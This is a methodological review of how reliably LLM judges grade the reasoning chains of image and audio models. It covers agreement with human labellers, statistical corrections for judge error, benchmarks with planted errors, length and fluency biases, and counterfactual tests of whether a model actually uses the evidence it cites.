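*VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles like those in IQ tests, includes a larger validation study. For 209 of the puzzles, a model has to describe the picture before solving the puzzle. GPT-5.2 then compares the description with the picture and with a human-verified reference description. It gives the whole description one perception label, based on whether the model described the objects, layout and answer options correctly.

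People labelled all 1,045 descriptions from five models by the same criterion. They agreed with GPT-5.2 on 92.8%, and the reported kappa is 0.86. (The published counts imply a kappa between 0.83 and 0.85. Setting chance agreement to exactly one half gives 0.86.)

The pooled figure hides large differences between models. The last column below is estimated by assuming that people and the judge passed the same number of each model's descriptions.

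| Model | Descriptions the judge passed | Agreement with people | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 12.0% | 97.1% | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.2% | 89.0% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.7% | 91.9% | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 93.8% | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 92.3% | 92.3% | 0.46 |

The judge failed 16 of GPT-4o's descriptions and disagreed with people about 16. If half of those disagreements were descriptions that the judge failed and people passed, people confirmed only eight of the judge's 16 failures. Pooling the models' results raises kappa because one model nearly always fails and the others usually pass, and telling those apart is easy. For studying a strong model's remaining perception errors, the figure for that model is more relevant than the pooled one.

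Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 relabel every description without seeing GPT-5.2's labels. The two judges agreed on 97.4% of the descriptions and disagreed about only 27, whereas GPT-5.2 and the people disagreed about 75. Claude therefore gave the same label as GPT-5.2 for at least 48 of those 75. Either the people made many careless mistakes or the two judges tend to miss the same things, and only rechecking those descriptions would show which. The paper also doesn't say whether the people saw GPT-5.2's labels, so it is unclear how independent the human labels were.

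### Which label is hardest to agree on

CAFE reports the lowest agreement for hallucinated sounds, at 89%, compared with 93% for missed sounds. With 100 items each, these figures are compatible with true rates of 81% to 94% and 86% to 97% respectively, which is too imprecise to establish that agreement is lower for hallucinated sounds than for missed ones.

Judges and people may disagree about where one type of error ends and a similar one begins. Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 sort a sample of wrong answers into categories and compared the results with labels that two human experts had agreed on.

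| Graders | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| People and GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 0.57 |
| People and Claude | 81.8% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 79.5% | 0.64 |
| All three | 68.2% | not given |

The reported sample size is 50, but the percentages only fit a sample of 44 (33, 36, 35 and 30 answers). Claude therefore leads GPT-5.2 by three answers.

The graders disagreed most about whether an error was one of fact or of reasoning. Under the instructions, an error is factual if the grader can name the false belief, and a reasoning error if the model misapplied something true. The well chain that treats all eight seconds as falling time already gets different labels under other definitions. Here it could fit either category, or count as a calculation error, since that category includes wrong formulas. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this boundary is awkward for their claim that putting text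 into an image leaves knowledge and reasoning intact. None of their categories covers a misread image, so the study doesn't show how well graders separate perception from usage.

*MMDS-Bench* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that question. A model sees a social media post and a reply, both containing images, and explains what each means and how the reply responds to the post, for example by agreeing or asking a question. Three people and three LLM judges scored each part of 600 responses from 1 to 5. The figures are rank correlations.

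| Part of the response | Between people | Between LLM judges | Average judge with average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the post | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Understanding the reply | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Relating the two | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The last column is higher partly because averaging three scores removes some of the noise in each. In every column, graders agree less about understanding than about the conclusion. Ding and colleagues suggest this is because the conclusion is scored against a definite standard, the correct label and its explanation, while a summary of a post can be partly right in many ways. Graders may disagree, for example, about whether to forgive a missing detail in a meme.

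One less flattering explanation is that nearly all the models scored high for understanding the post, averaging between 4.35 and 4.92, and rank correlations tend to be low when scores hardly vary. Another is that the LLM judges knew the correct label. Across the 800 pairs of messages for which models had to write explanations, the judges gave an average score of 4.81 for relating the two messages when the model's label was right and 2.20 when it was wrong. Some of the agreement about reasoning may therefore be agreement about whether the answer was right, which the judges could easily tell from the label they were given.

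These studies suggest that agreement depends more on how definite the question is than on whether the label concerns perception or usage. A yes-or-no question about a picture with a detailed reference produced high agreement in VRIQ, while a five-point scale for understanding produced much less. Yeadon and colleagues found a similar gap in physics solutions, where people agreed twice as often on whether there was an error as on which step it first appeared in. None of these studies had people label perception, usage and omissions independently in the same audio chains, so anyone building such a grader will have to measure agreement themselves.

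### A procedure for checking a judge

The first step is to fix the items to be labeled. If the judge finds six claims in a chain and a person finds nine, their lists differ before any labels are compared. Splitting the chains into claims beforehand and giving everyone the same claims avoids this. For omissions, the items are the required sounds on the list prepared for each question.

Two people should then label the claims separately, with access to the recording but not to the judge's labels or each other's. As with the judge, it is best to hide the final answer while they label perception and usage.

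The sample must contain enough errors to estimate a judge's sensitivity, the share of errors it finds. If 10% of claims are wrong, 100 random claims will include about ten errors. A judge that finds eight of ten has a measured sensitivity of 80%, but the 95% interval runs from 49% to 94%. If it finds 80 of 100, the interval runs from 71% to 87%, but a random sample would need about 1,000 claims to include 100 errors.

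It takes less labeling to have people check a larger share of the claims that the judge flagged, since more of those will be wrong. For example, if the judge flags 170 of 1,000 claims, people could label half of the flagged claims and a tenth of the others, in random order so that they can't tell which ones were flagged. The results then need weighting to account for the uneven sampling.

| | All claims | Claims people label | Errors they find | Errors after weighting |
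|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged | 170 | 85 | 40 | 40 × 2 = 80 |
| Judge passed | 830 | 83 | 2 | 2 × 10 = 20 |

The judge appears to have found 95% of the errors (40 of 42) without weights, but the weighted figure is 80% (80 of 100). One more error among the 83 passed claims would lower the weighted estimate to 73%, so passed claims deserve a good share of the labelling effort, even though most of them are correct.

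A third person can settle the disagreements, ideally without knowing who gave which label, but the agreement between the first two people should be calculated first. Ding and colleagues calculated it for 600 posts and replies, found a kappa of 0.74 for the main label, and only then resolved the differences by discussion. If people agree poorly with each other, the definitions need work, and a low score for the judge is weak evidence that the judge is bad.

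Finally, a report should give the results for each label separately, with the counts. If the judge finds 34 of 40 perception errors and 6 of 12 usage errors, its overall sensitivity is 77%, but its sensitivity is 85% for perception errors (with an interval from 71% to 93%) and 50% for usage errors (25% to 75%). The width of the second interval shows that more data is needed for the usage label.

These intervals treat every error as independent, but errors in one chain are often related because one misheard sound can cause several. The 600 responses in the study by Ding and colleagues came from only 50 pairs of messages, so they carry less information than 600 unrelated responses would. The usual remedy is to resample whole recordings. The analyst draws recordings at random with replacement until there are as many as before, recalculates the figure, repeats this thousands of times and takes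 the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used an LLM to decide whether comments in reviews of scientific papers were similar, resampled its 82 papers 10,000 times in this way.

### Correcting an error rate for the judge's mistakes

Knowing a judge's sensitivity and specificity makes it possible to correct the error rate measured with it. For example, if a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 grades 1,000 steps, 100 of which are wrong, it flags 80 of the wrong steps and 90 of the 900 correct ones. The measured error rate is then 17%, although the true rate is 10%, and more than half of the flags are false alarms.

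To work backwards from the 17%, subtract the false-alarm rate (1 minus the specificity) and rescale:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

= (0.17 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same problem when used to estimate how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it in the form above for a model's failure rate.

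With this judge, false alarms and missed errors cancel out when a third of the steps are wrong. The uncorrected error rate is too high when fewer steps are wrong, because false alarms then outnumber missed errors, and too low when more are. A model with a true error rate of 60% would get a measured rate of 52%. The gap between that model and the one with a true rate of 10% would shrink from 50 points to 35, so uncorrected rates make models look more alike than they are.

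The correction makes the estimate less precise. Lee and colleagues' formula accounts for uncertainty from three samples: the steps the judge graded, the correct steps used to estimate specificity, and the wrong steps used to estimate sensitivity. If people label 200 random steps, of which 20 are wrong, the corrected rate is about 10% plus or minus 7 percentage points. Having the judge grade far more than 1,000 steps only reduces this margin to 6 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels. A balanced set of 100 wrong and 100 correct steps gives a slightly wider margin of 8 points. It estimates sensitivity better but the false-alarm rate less well, and the false-alarm rate matters more when errors are rare.

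Those 200 human labels alone would give an estimate of 10% plus or minus 4 points, which is more precise than the corrected figure. Lee and colleagues work out when a judge is worth using, which depends heavily on the judge's quality. With a judge that has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98, the same 200 labels and 1,000 judged steps would give an interval of about plus or minus 3 points.

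Another way to use both, called PPI++, is to start from the error rate people find and adjust it using the judge's flags. Say people find errors in 11% of the 200 steps, while the judge flags 19% of those steps and 17% of the full set. The 200 steps seem to be slightly worse than average, so the estimate should come down a little. Subtracting half the difference between the judge's two rates would give 10%. PPI++ sets the size of the adjustment to make the estimate as precise as possible. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares PPI++ with the Rogan–Gladen correction, which becomes unstable when the judge's sensitivity is close to its false-alarm rate. If the two are equal, the judge's flags carry no information and the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by zero.

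The older correction has the advantage that a developer could measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for many models. This only works if the error rates are the same for every model, and the results from VRIQ cast doubt on that. If its judge's sensitivity and specificity had been constant across models, agreement with people would have moved steadily in one direction as the share of passed descriptions rose. Instead, agreement was lowest for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose share was in the middle. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* makes a similar assumption when it applies figures measured on AI-written reviews to pairs of human reviews, and describes the assumption as plausible but untested.

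Sensitivity must also refer to the same items as the error rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a judge for customer transaction agents, measured sensitivity by type of failure but corrected a rate per conversational turn, so it presents the corrected figures only as an illustration. The judge's sensitivity was about 0.2, and in one batch it flagged nothing at all. Dividing zero by 0.2 still gives zero, so the correction could not reveal the errors the judge had missed, and people would have had to read some of those conversations to find them.

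## Mistakes LLM judges make when grading steps

A judge's sensitivity is hard to measure on ordinary chains, because people first have to find the errors the judge missed. Test sets with known errors avoid this problem. Some contain real chains with a label on every step, and others contain good chains in which researchers have planted a mistake.

### AudioProcessBench

The 3,872 chains in AudioProcessBench answer questions from MMAR and two other audio benchmarks, and 47% of the answers are right. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus separately labelled all 23,497 steps, with access to the recording and the correct answer. The amount of human review then depended on how well the two models agreed.

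People checked only a sample of 200 of the chains on which the models' labels matched throughout. The two reviewers agreed with each other on the position of errors more than 95% of the time, but their agreement doesn't show how often the models were right. Where the models disagreed, two people labelled each chain and a third settled any differences. Zhao and colleagues dropped chains on which all three people differed, and some on which the models disagreed badly. The benchmark therefore leaves out some of the hardest cases, and judges will probably do worse on unfiltered chains.

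The judges under test hear the recording and read the steps and the final answer, but don't get the correct answer. Their main score is the PRMScore, which comes from earlier benchmarks for process reward models. The paper doesn't print the overall formula, but it describes the version for a single error type as a harmonic mean:

PRMScore = 2 × sensitivity × specificity ÷ (sensitivity + specificity)

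Here sensitivity covers only the steps with that type of error, while specificity covers all correct steps. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a judge that passes every step scores 0.

Gemini-3-Flash averaged 74.1 across the six error types, and the best open models, Step-Audio-R1 and Qwen3-Omni, averaged 71.3 and 69.2. Random guessing averaged 44.2. Gemini-3-Flash may have a small advantage because a model from its family helped write the labels.

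The PRMScore doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too harsh. But Zhao and colleagues also report the plain average of sensitivity and specificity, and the two averages are enough to work out both rates. The table gives the results for three judges.

| | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Qwen3-Omni | Step-Audio-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence errors found | 30% | 58% | 71% |
| Semantic errors found | 30% | 57% | 67% |
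| Temporal errors found | 25% | 55% | 60% |
| Acoustic attribute errors found | 25% | 46% | 61% |
| Binding errors found | 48% | 73% | 78% |
| Reasoning errors found | 26% | 59% | 68% |
| Correct steps passed | 82% | 86% | 76% |

(The same calculation fails for Gemini-3-Flash. For three error types its harmonic mean is higher than its plain average, which is impossible if both describe the same judgements.)

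Qwen3-Omni and Step-Audio-R1 score similarly but make different mistakes. Qwen3-Omni misses more errors, while Step-Audio-R1 wrongly flags about a quarter of the correct steps. Both are best at catching binding errors, where evidence doesn't support the conclusion or belongs to something else. A judge can often spot these from the text, whereas checking a claim about pitch or emotion requires careful listening.

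Weighted by how often each error type occurs, Qwen3-Omni's detection rates are about 53% for perception errors and 68% for usage errors. A developer relying on its flags would therefore underestimate the share of errors that come from mishearing.

Putting three graded examples in the prompt helped most of the judges. It raised Gemini-3-Flash's overall score from 64.3 to 67.9 and Gemma-4-E4B's from 38.1 to 50.5. But it lowered the score of Qwen2-Audio, an older model, from 43.5 to 34.5, so the examples need to be tested with each judge.

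### Two image benchmarks from 2025

*VisualPRM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced VisualProcessBench, which has human labels on 26,950 steps from 2,866 solutions to problems with images. It scores judges by macro F1, the average of their F1 scores for finding correct steps and for finding wrong steps.

Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 62.3 and GPT-4o 60.3. Most of the open models scored close to 50, the score for random guessing. InternVL2.5-8B scored 76.8 on correct steps but only 19.2 on wrong ones, because it passed nearly every step. A judge that passed every step would score about 81 and 0, for a macro F1 of 41. When a judge is this lenient, the error rates it gives are low for every model and barely differ between good and bad ones.

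Training reduced this problem. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter process reward model on about 400,000 solutions, and it scored 62.0. Software labeled a step in the training data correct if at least one of 16 attempts to continue from it reached the right answer. Such labels are easy to produce, but they mark a bad step as correct when an attempt happens to recover from it.

Ai and colleagues tested whether judges could find errors and name their type. GPT-4o scored 85.1 out of 100 for step correctness and 52.9 for identifying reasoning errors, but only 9.6 for visual interpretation errors. GPT-4o may have flagged some of the visual errors as another type, but its counts of perception errors would still have been nearly useless.

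They also built a training set of 173,000 graded solutions. GPT-4o inserted errors into some and labelled natural errors in others. During training, the judge sometimes had to solve the problem itself before grading. After training, InternVL2.5-8B's score for step correctness rose from 25.6 to 84.5, and its score for visual errors rose from 0 to 31.0, well above GPT-4o's. These results don't separate the effect of solving first from the effect of the extra data.

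All of these judges are old, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. For any new judge, it is still worth comparing how often it detects an error with how often it names the error correctly.

### Picking answers and judging one's own chains

Step grades can help choose among several answers to the same question. AudioProcessBench adds up the step scores of each reasoning chain and picks the answer from the chain with the highest total. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, the chosen answer was right 59.4% of the time, compared with 47.5% for random scores. A vote among the chains' answers, weighted by score, raised accuracy to 61.5%.

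Judges that were better at grading steps did not always pick better answers. Step-Audio-R1 was slightly better than Qwen3-Omni at finding errors, but it chose the right answer 55.0% of the time, compared with 57.3% for Qwen3-Omni. Adding up the step scores may partly explain this, since a long chain of adequate steps can outscore a short chain of excellent ones. The comparison also doesn't include ordinary majority voting, which needs no judge, so it is unclear how much the judges contribute to the voting results.

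On images, Wang and colleagues found a larger benefit from a trained judge. InternVL2.5-8B averaged 32.8% on seven benchmarks with a single attempt. Having a judge choose the best of eight attempts raised this to 33.2% when the judge was the same model, 34.2% when it was a 78-billion-parameter model, and 41.1% when it was the trained reward model. The untrained judges gave most solutions similar scores, so the scores were little help in choosing between them.

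A model that judges its own reasoning chains may repeat the mistakes it made when writing them. Zhao and colleagues compared six models' PRMScores on their own chains with their scores on other models' chains. Four scored lower on their own, and the gap was largest for Step-Audio-R1 and Qwen3-Omni, the two strongest. Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemma-3n-E4B scored higher on their own. A strong model's remaining errors may also be harder for any judge to find, which could explain part of the gap.

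A second judge from a different model family can help distinguish between these explanations. If it flags many errors that a model passes in its own chains, and this difference doesn't appear on other models' chains, the model probably has a blind spot for its own errors. An outside judge is the obvious remedy, although AudioProcessBench doesn't measure how much accuracy it restores.

### Planting and deleting steps

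In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) started with 450 mathematical solutions from PRM800K in which people had marked every step as correct. A language model rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed from the steps before it. Three judges then did two tasks. In the first, they saw the solution up to the altered step and decided whether that step followed. In the second, they saw the whole solution and had to say which step was wrong, if any.

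| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step: errors detected | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| One step: false alarms | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Whole chain: errors detected | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Whole chain: exact step found | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Whole chain: false alarms | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

The false-alarm figures come from running the judges on the original solutions. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored best on the first task, but it also rejected nearly 30% of the good steps.

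In the second task, even o4-mini reported an error in 40% of the unaltered solutions. If 100 of 1,000 chains contained an error, a judge with o4-mini's rates would flag 94 of those and 364 of the other 900, so about four in five flags would be false. Asking about one step at a time produced far fewer false alarms per question, but a long chain requires many questions.

Mittal and Arike estimate that combining the three judges could raise detection above 98%. But if a flag from any one judge were enough to reject a step, the combination would also reject between 30% and 51% of good steps.

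The judges also tended to place the error too early. When they reported an error in an altered solution, the step they named came 0.4 to 1.2 steps before the real one on average, counting exact matches as zero. In audio chains, observations usually come before inferences, so the same tendency could lead judges to label some usage errors as perception errors. The planted errors that o4-mini missed were in steps with fewer mathematical symbols. Most reasoning about audio is prose with hardly any symbols, so judges may miss errors there too.

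To test whether judges notice omissions, Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and asked the judges to rate completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% deleted, the three judges still gave average scores between 2.9 and 3.3. GPT-4.1 gave 2.95 when it had only the shortened solution, but 2.17 when it also had the original and a list of the deleted steps. No person checked which score was fairer, but the drop supports giving the judge a list of required evidence instead of asking whether a chain seems complete.

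### Planted errors with the right answer

*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents M-JudgeBench, a benchmark that has 738 pairs of reasoning chains about images. Each pair contains a clean chain and an altered version with errors planted in the reasoning but a correct final answer. A judge sees both chains together and picks the better one, so guessing is right half the time.

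| Judge | Perception errors | Logic errors | Slips such as misspellings and swapped digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5, thinking mode | 96.8% | 97.5% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 97.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.3% | 95.4% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.8% | 58.4% | 41.3% |

The strong judges' results look much better than those for audio steps, but this task is easier because the judge can compare two nearly identical texts to find where they differ. A judge grading a single chain has no second text to compare it with.

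Judges can also detect some planted errors without the image. In one published example, a family tree shows an affected daughter, and the altered chain calls her a son. The rest of the chain still refers to her as female, so the text contradicts itself. The perception column therefore doesn't purely measure checking against the image. The logic column has a similar problem. In one example, the planted "logic" error misdescribes the membranes of a mitochondrion in the picture, which is closer to a perception error.

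### A right answer or a finished one

Judges that know the correct answer may grade reasoning that reaches it more generously. None of these benchmarks isolates that effect, because none gives a judge the same chain of reasoning once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. M-JudgeBench does show that strong judges can notice a mistake in a chain that ends in the right answer, at least when they see an error-free chain alongside it.

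A related experiment in *VERIFY* (Bi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether including an answer raises the score. The paper's 600 visual puzzles come from China's civil service examination, and each has human-written reasoning. Three judges scored 40 responses from OpenAI's o1, only six of which had the right answer, on how well their reasoning matched the human version. The judges used a ten-point scale and scored the responses with and without o1's chosen option.

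| Judge | With o1's choice | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 7.8 | 6.5 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 8.0 | 7.5 | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.1 | 8.3 | −0.2 |

(These are averages over three versions of the human reasoning, with differences taken before rounding.)

Adding a choice that was usually wrong raised the two DeepSeek judges' scores. Bi and colleagues suggest that the choice made the reasoning look complete. Llama's scores fell slightly, so the effect depends on the judge. All three judges were generous with or without the choice, although a high score for similar reasoning isn't necessarily a mistake when the answer is wrong.

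A judge influenced by the final answer would give much higher step scores to chains with right answers. Good reasoning produces the same pattern, so telling the two apart requires regrading the steps with the answers hidden. Hiding the answer lowered the two DeepSeek judges' inflated scores, which is some evidence that it helps, but doesn't establish that their step labels became more accurate. Many chains also reveal the answer before the last line, so removing that line doesn't always hide it.

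### Fluent chains

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, asked judges whether answers were correct, first without the chain of thought and then with it, without showing them the correct answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 had answered 46.4% of 500 factual questions correctly. GPT-4o accepted about 17% of DeepSeek's wrong answers when it saw only the answers, and about 87% when it also saw the chains of thought. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share rose from about 12% to 63%.

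Claude became stricter when given chains from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, and its agreement with the true labels rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. When Qwen3-8B was the judge, it went from accepting 57.8% of the answers to accepting 88.0%, although only 23.2% were right. A pass rate that rises far above the known accuracy is therefore a warning sign, especially when it does so for chains from one particular model.

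When a judge labels the final answer, the remedy is to hide the reasoning chain from it. This raised GPT-4o's agreement with the true labels from 51.6% to 88.0% on DeepSeek-V3.1's answers to the factual questions. It appeared to do harm on grade-school maths, where agreement fell from 95.0% to 66.4%, but 95.6% of those answers were right, so a judge could do well by accepting every answer.

In a fairer comparison, using 140 harder maths answers, half of them wrong, hiding the chain from the judge raised agreement from 56.4% to 80.0% for Qwen3-14B and from 90.0% to 95.7% for GPT-4o. It lowered agreement from 63.6% to 52.9% for Llama3-8B. The second call in the sample prompt avoids the problem by giving the judge the correct answer instead of the chain.

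Step labels are harder to protect, because the judge has to read the chain. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about the Earth orbiting the Sun, at the start of chains written by Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, though the answers had not changed. Putting the sentences at the end reduced it only to 39.2%. When all four sentences at the start were false, the rate was 23.4%, slightly higher than with true ones. The interruption seems to have affected GPT-4o's grading more than the false facts did.

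A grader may therefore penalise a chain that opens with harmless background sounds and overlook errors in one that flows well. Checking each claim against a reference should reduce this problem, but these experiments didn't test whether it does. A developer can check for the problem by having the grader score a smooth and a clumsy version of the same claims.

### Long chains

M-JudgeBench measures length bias with 325 pairs of reasoning chains in which the shorter chain is right and 325 in which the longer one is. A judge that ignored length should do about equally well on both sets. GPT-4.1 picked the right chain in 33.5% of the first set and 79.4% of the second, so it chose the longer chain 73% of the time overall. Qwen3-VL-4B favored shorter chains, scoring 76.9% on the first set and 40.3% on the second.

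Judges also prefer a worked solution to a bare answer. Another 960 pairs each contained a correct answer without reasoning and a wrong answer with a full chain. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct answer in only 23.3% of these pairs, and GPT-4.1 in 4.4%. Chen and colleagues used questions that all their chain-writing models, including these two, had failed, so the judges had little chance of recognizing the right answer on their own.

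Comparing a judge's scores for long and short chains that people rated equally good can reveal length bias in existing grades. A correlation between score and length isn't enough, because the quality of the chains may also vary with length.

Training on pairs that mix length and correctness helps reduce length bias. Training on ordinary comparison data raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on all the length-bias pairs, including those with bare answers, from 24.7% to 26.2%. Further reinforcement learning, in which half the data came from specially built long and short chains, raised it to 44.5%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

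### A planted-error test

A developer can build a similar test for their own judge from about 100 chains that people have checked and found free of errors. Each chain needs three versions, all with the same final answer. For the well problem, they could be:

| Version | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 s, correct physics, about 260 m | 200–300 m |
| Perception error | 7.5 s, correct physics, about 230 m | 200–300 m |
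| Usage error | 8 s, but assumes that the sound takes one second to return, leaving a 7 s fall and 240 m | 200–300 m |

In the usage version, the interval is correct, but sound needs only about 0.7 seconds to travel 240 metres.

A language model can write the altered versions, with a few precautions:

1. Carry the planted error through every later line, so that the chain doesn't contradict itself as the family-tree example does.
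2. Have the same model reword the clean version, so that the judge can't recognise an altered chain by its style.
3. Ask a person to confirm that each altered chain contains exactly one original error, that the error is of the intended type, and that the answer has not changed.
4. Mix all the versions together and show them to the judge one at a time, using the prompt it will have in practice.

A flag counts as a detection only if it is on the planted claim. Otherwise a judge that flags something in every chain would get a perfect score. It is also worth recording whether the judge chose the right label. Here are invented results for 100 chains:

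| Version | Judge flags the planted claim | Judge also gives the right label |
|---|---|---|
| Perception error | 62 | 58 |
| Usage error | 81 | 49 |

Suppose the judge also flags something in 12 of the 100 clean chains. It finds 62% of perception errors (95% interval 52% to 71%) and 81% of usage errors (72% to 87%). But it mislabels 32 of the 81 usage errors it finds. Its flags would be useful for finding bad chains, but its labels would be a poor guide to whether to improve a model's hearing or its reasoning.

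The same chains can test what the published tests leave out. Replacing the right answer with a wrong option, without changing the reasoning, shows whether the answer affects the step labels. If the judge finds 62 perception errors with the right answer and 80 with a wrong one, it is relying on the answer. Adding a few true but irrelevant sentences to the clean chains shows whether clumsy writing causes false alarms.

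Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones models make naturally, so correcting a measured error rate still requires human labels on real chains rather than these percentages. The planted test is most useful for comparing judges or prompts before collecting those labels, since there is little point in paying for them if the judge can't find planted errors.

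## Testing whether cited evidence affected the answer

Even a judge that found every planted error would be reading only the reasoning chain. A usage label, such as CAFE's "misused", describes how the chain uses a piece of evidence, but it doesn't show whether the model would have answered differently without that evidence.

The well chain times the splash at eight seconds, calculates 260 metres and picks 200–300, and all its labels are good. But the model might have been biased towards 200–300 from the start, perhaps because a similar question appeared in its training data, and then written a derivation to fit. The text could be identical either way. Conversely, a model can rely on a sound that its chain never mentions, and the judge then records an omission.

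The direct test is to change the evidence and ask the same question again. An evaluator edits the recording so that the splash comes after six seconds and changes nothing else, which makes 100–200 metres the right answer. The two recordings are a counterfactual pair, two inputs that differ only in the evidence the question asks about. A model that picks 200–300 metres both times either didn't use the interval or didn't detect that it had changed. Finding out which requires measuring separately what the model perceived.

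### Boxes, descriptions and five outcomes

*See, Think, Use* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of whether cited evidence affected the answers of models that read images. The model answers two extra questions about each item, and the test requires no access to the model's internals.

The first is a box-drawing probe, in which the model draws a box around every instance of an object, such as each leg of an animal. If the question is whether an object is present, a box must match the object's true position (the shared area must be at least half of the combined area), and the model must draw no box if the object is absent. If the question is how many there are, the number of boxes must equal the true count. Ding and colleagues chose boxes because a model can recall that pigs have four legs, but has to look at the picture to locate each leg. For counting questions, though, the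 scoring ignores where the boxes are.

The second is a text-replacement probe, used in *Lost in Perception*, which replaces the image with a correct written description. If the model still fails, its reasoning is at fault. For edited images of animals, the description states the number of legs, and both of the main models passed at least 98% of the time.

Together with the original answer, the probes give five outcomes:

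| Boxes | Answer from the description | Answer from the image | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Either | Right | Genuine |
| Wrong | Either | Right | Right without seeing |
| Wrong | Either | Wrong | See error |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Think error |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Seen, not used |

"Genuine" is too strong a label, because a model can draw the right boxes and still get the right answer from memory. "Seen, not used" can also be too broad. On two datasets the team didn't run the text probe and assumed that the model would have passed it, so any reasoning errors there count as failures to use the evidence.

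### The USE rate and the edited pig

The five outcomes describe single answers. To find out whether answers depend on perception, Ding and colleagues compare pairs of images and calculate a rate called USE:

USE = P( C(v, q) ≠ C(v′, q) | A(v, q) ≁ A(v′, q) )

Here v and v′ are the two images, q is the question, C is the model's answer and A is the set of boxes it draws. The sign ≁ means that the model perceived a difference between the images, for example by drawing more boxes on one of them. USE is the share of pairs with different answers among the pairs that the model perceived differently. Both images come with the same question, so the wording alone would suggest the same answer for both. Calculating USE doesn't require knowing the right answer.

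One example is a picture of a pig from VLMs-are-Biased, a dataset of pictures of familiar things edited to contradict expectations. Say the edit gives the pig a fifth leg. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, draws boxes around five legs in the edited picture and four in the original, but answers "four" both times. The outcome is "seen, not used" because the boxes are right and the model can answer from a description. The pair lowers the USE rate because the answer stayed the same when the boxes changed.

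A common alternative is to replace the picture with a plain grey one and see whether the answer changes. The answer does change for the pig, which would suggest that the model was using the picture. Across the dataset, a grey image changed 95% of Qwen's answers, although the model's USE rate was only 11%. Ding and colleagues explain the difference by comparing Qwen's answers with and without an image. Qwen gave the familiar count for 76% of the edited items with an image and 17% without one, so a picture of a pig seems to prompt the model to answer from what it knows about pigs.

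The rates vary greatly between datasets:

| Dataset | What differs between the images | Qwen3-VL-8B | With chain of thought | InternVL3.5-8B | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAF (subset) | One object removed | 92.2% | 85.9% | 78.0% | 79.6% |
| NaturalBench | Two photographs with opposite answers | 85.0% | not run | 67.8% | not run |
| VLMs-are-Biased | An edit that contradicts a familiar count | 10.9% | 13.6% | 24.6% | 30.4% |
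| MathVerse | No pairs (different definition) | 81.9% | 92.4% | 81.1% | 86.0% |
| DynaMath | No pairs (different definition) | 90.2% | 94.9% | 78.4% | 87.0% |

A larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, had rates of 84.2% on BEAF and 19.6% on VLMs-are-Biased. So answers usually followed perception, except where a strong expectation contradicted it.

Writing out the reasoning hardly helped with the edited images, and on BEAF it lowered Qwen's rate. The chains that went wrong there often described a removed object as present because the scene suggested it, such as a horse inferred from a mounted police officer. If the same model draws no box when asked to find the horse, its perception was correct and the error was in how it used the evidence. A grader that sees only the text would call this a perception error, and a developer relying on the text would try to fix the model's perception instead of its use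 of evidence.

On VLMs-are-Biased, with small images and no chain of thought, see errors were more common than unused evidence, so the low rates there don't mean that unused evidence was the main problem. For Qwen, 69% of answers were see errors and 27% were "seen, not used". For InternVL, 89% were see errors and 4% were "seen, not used".

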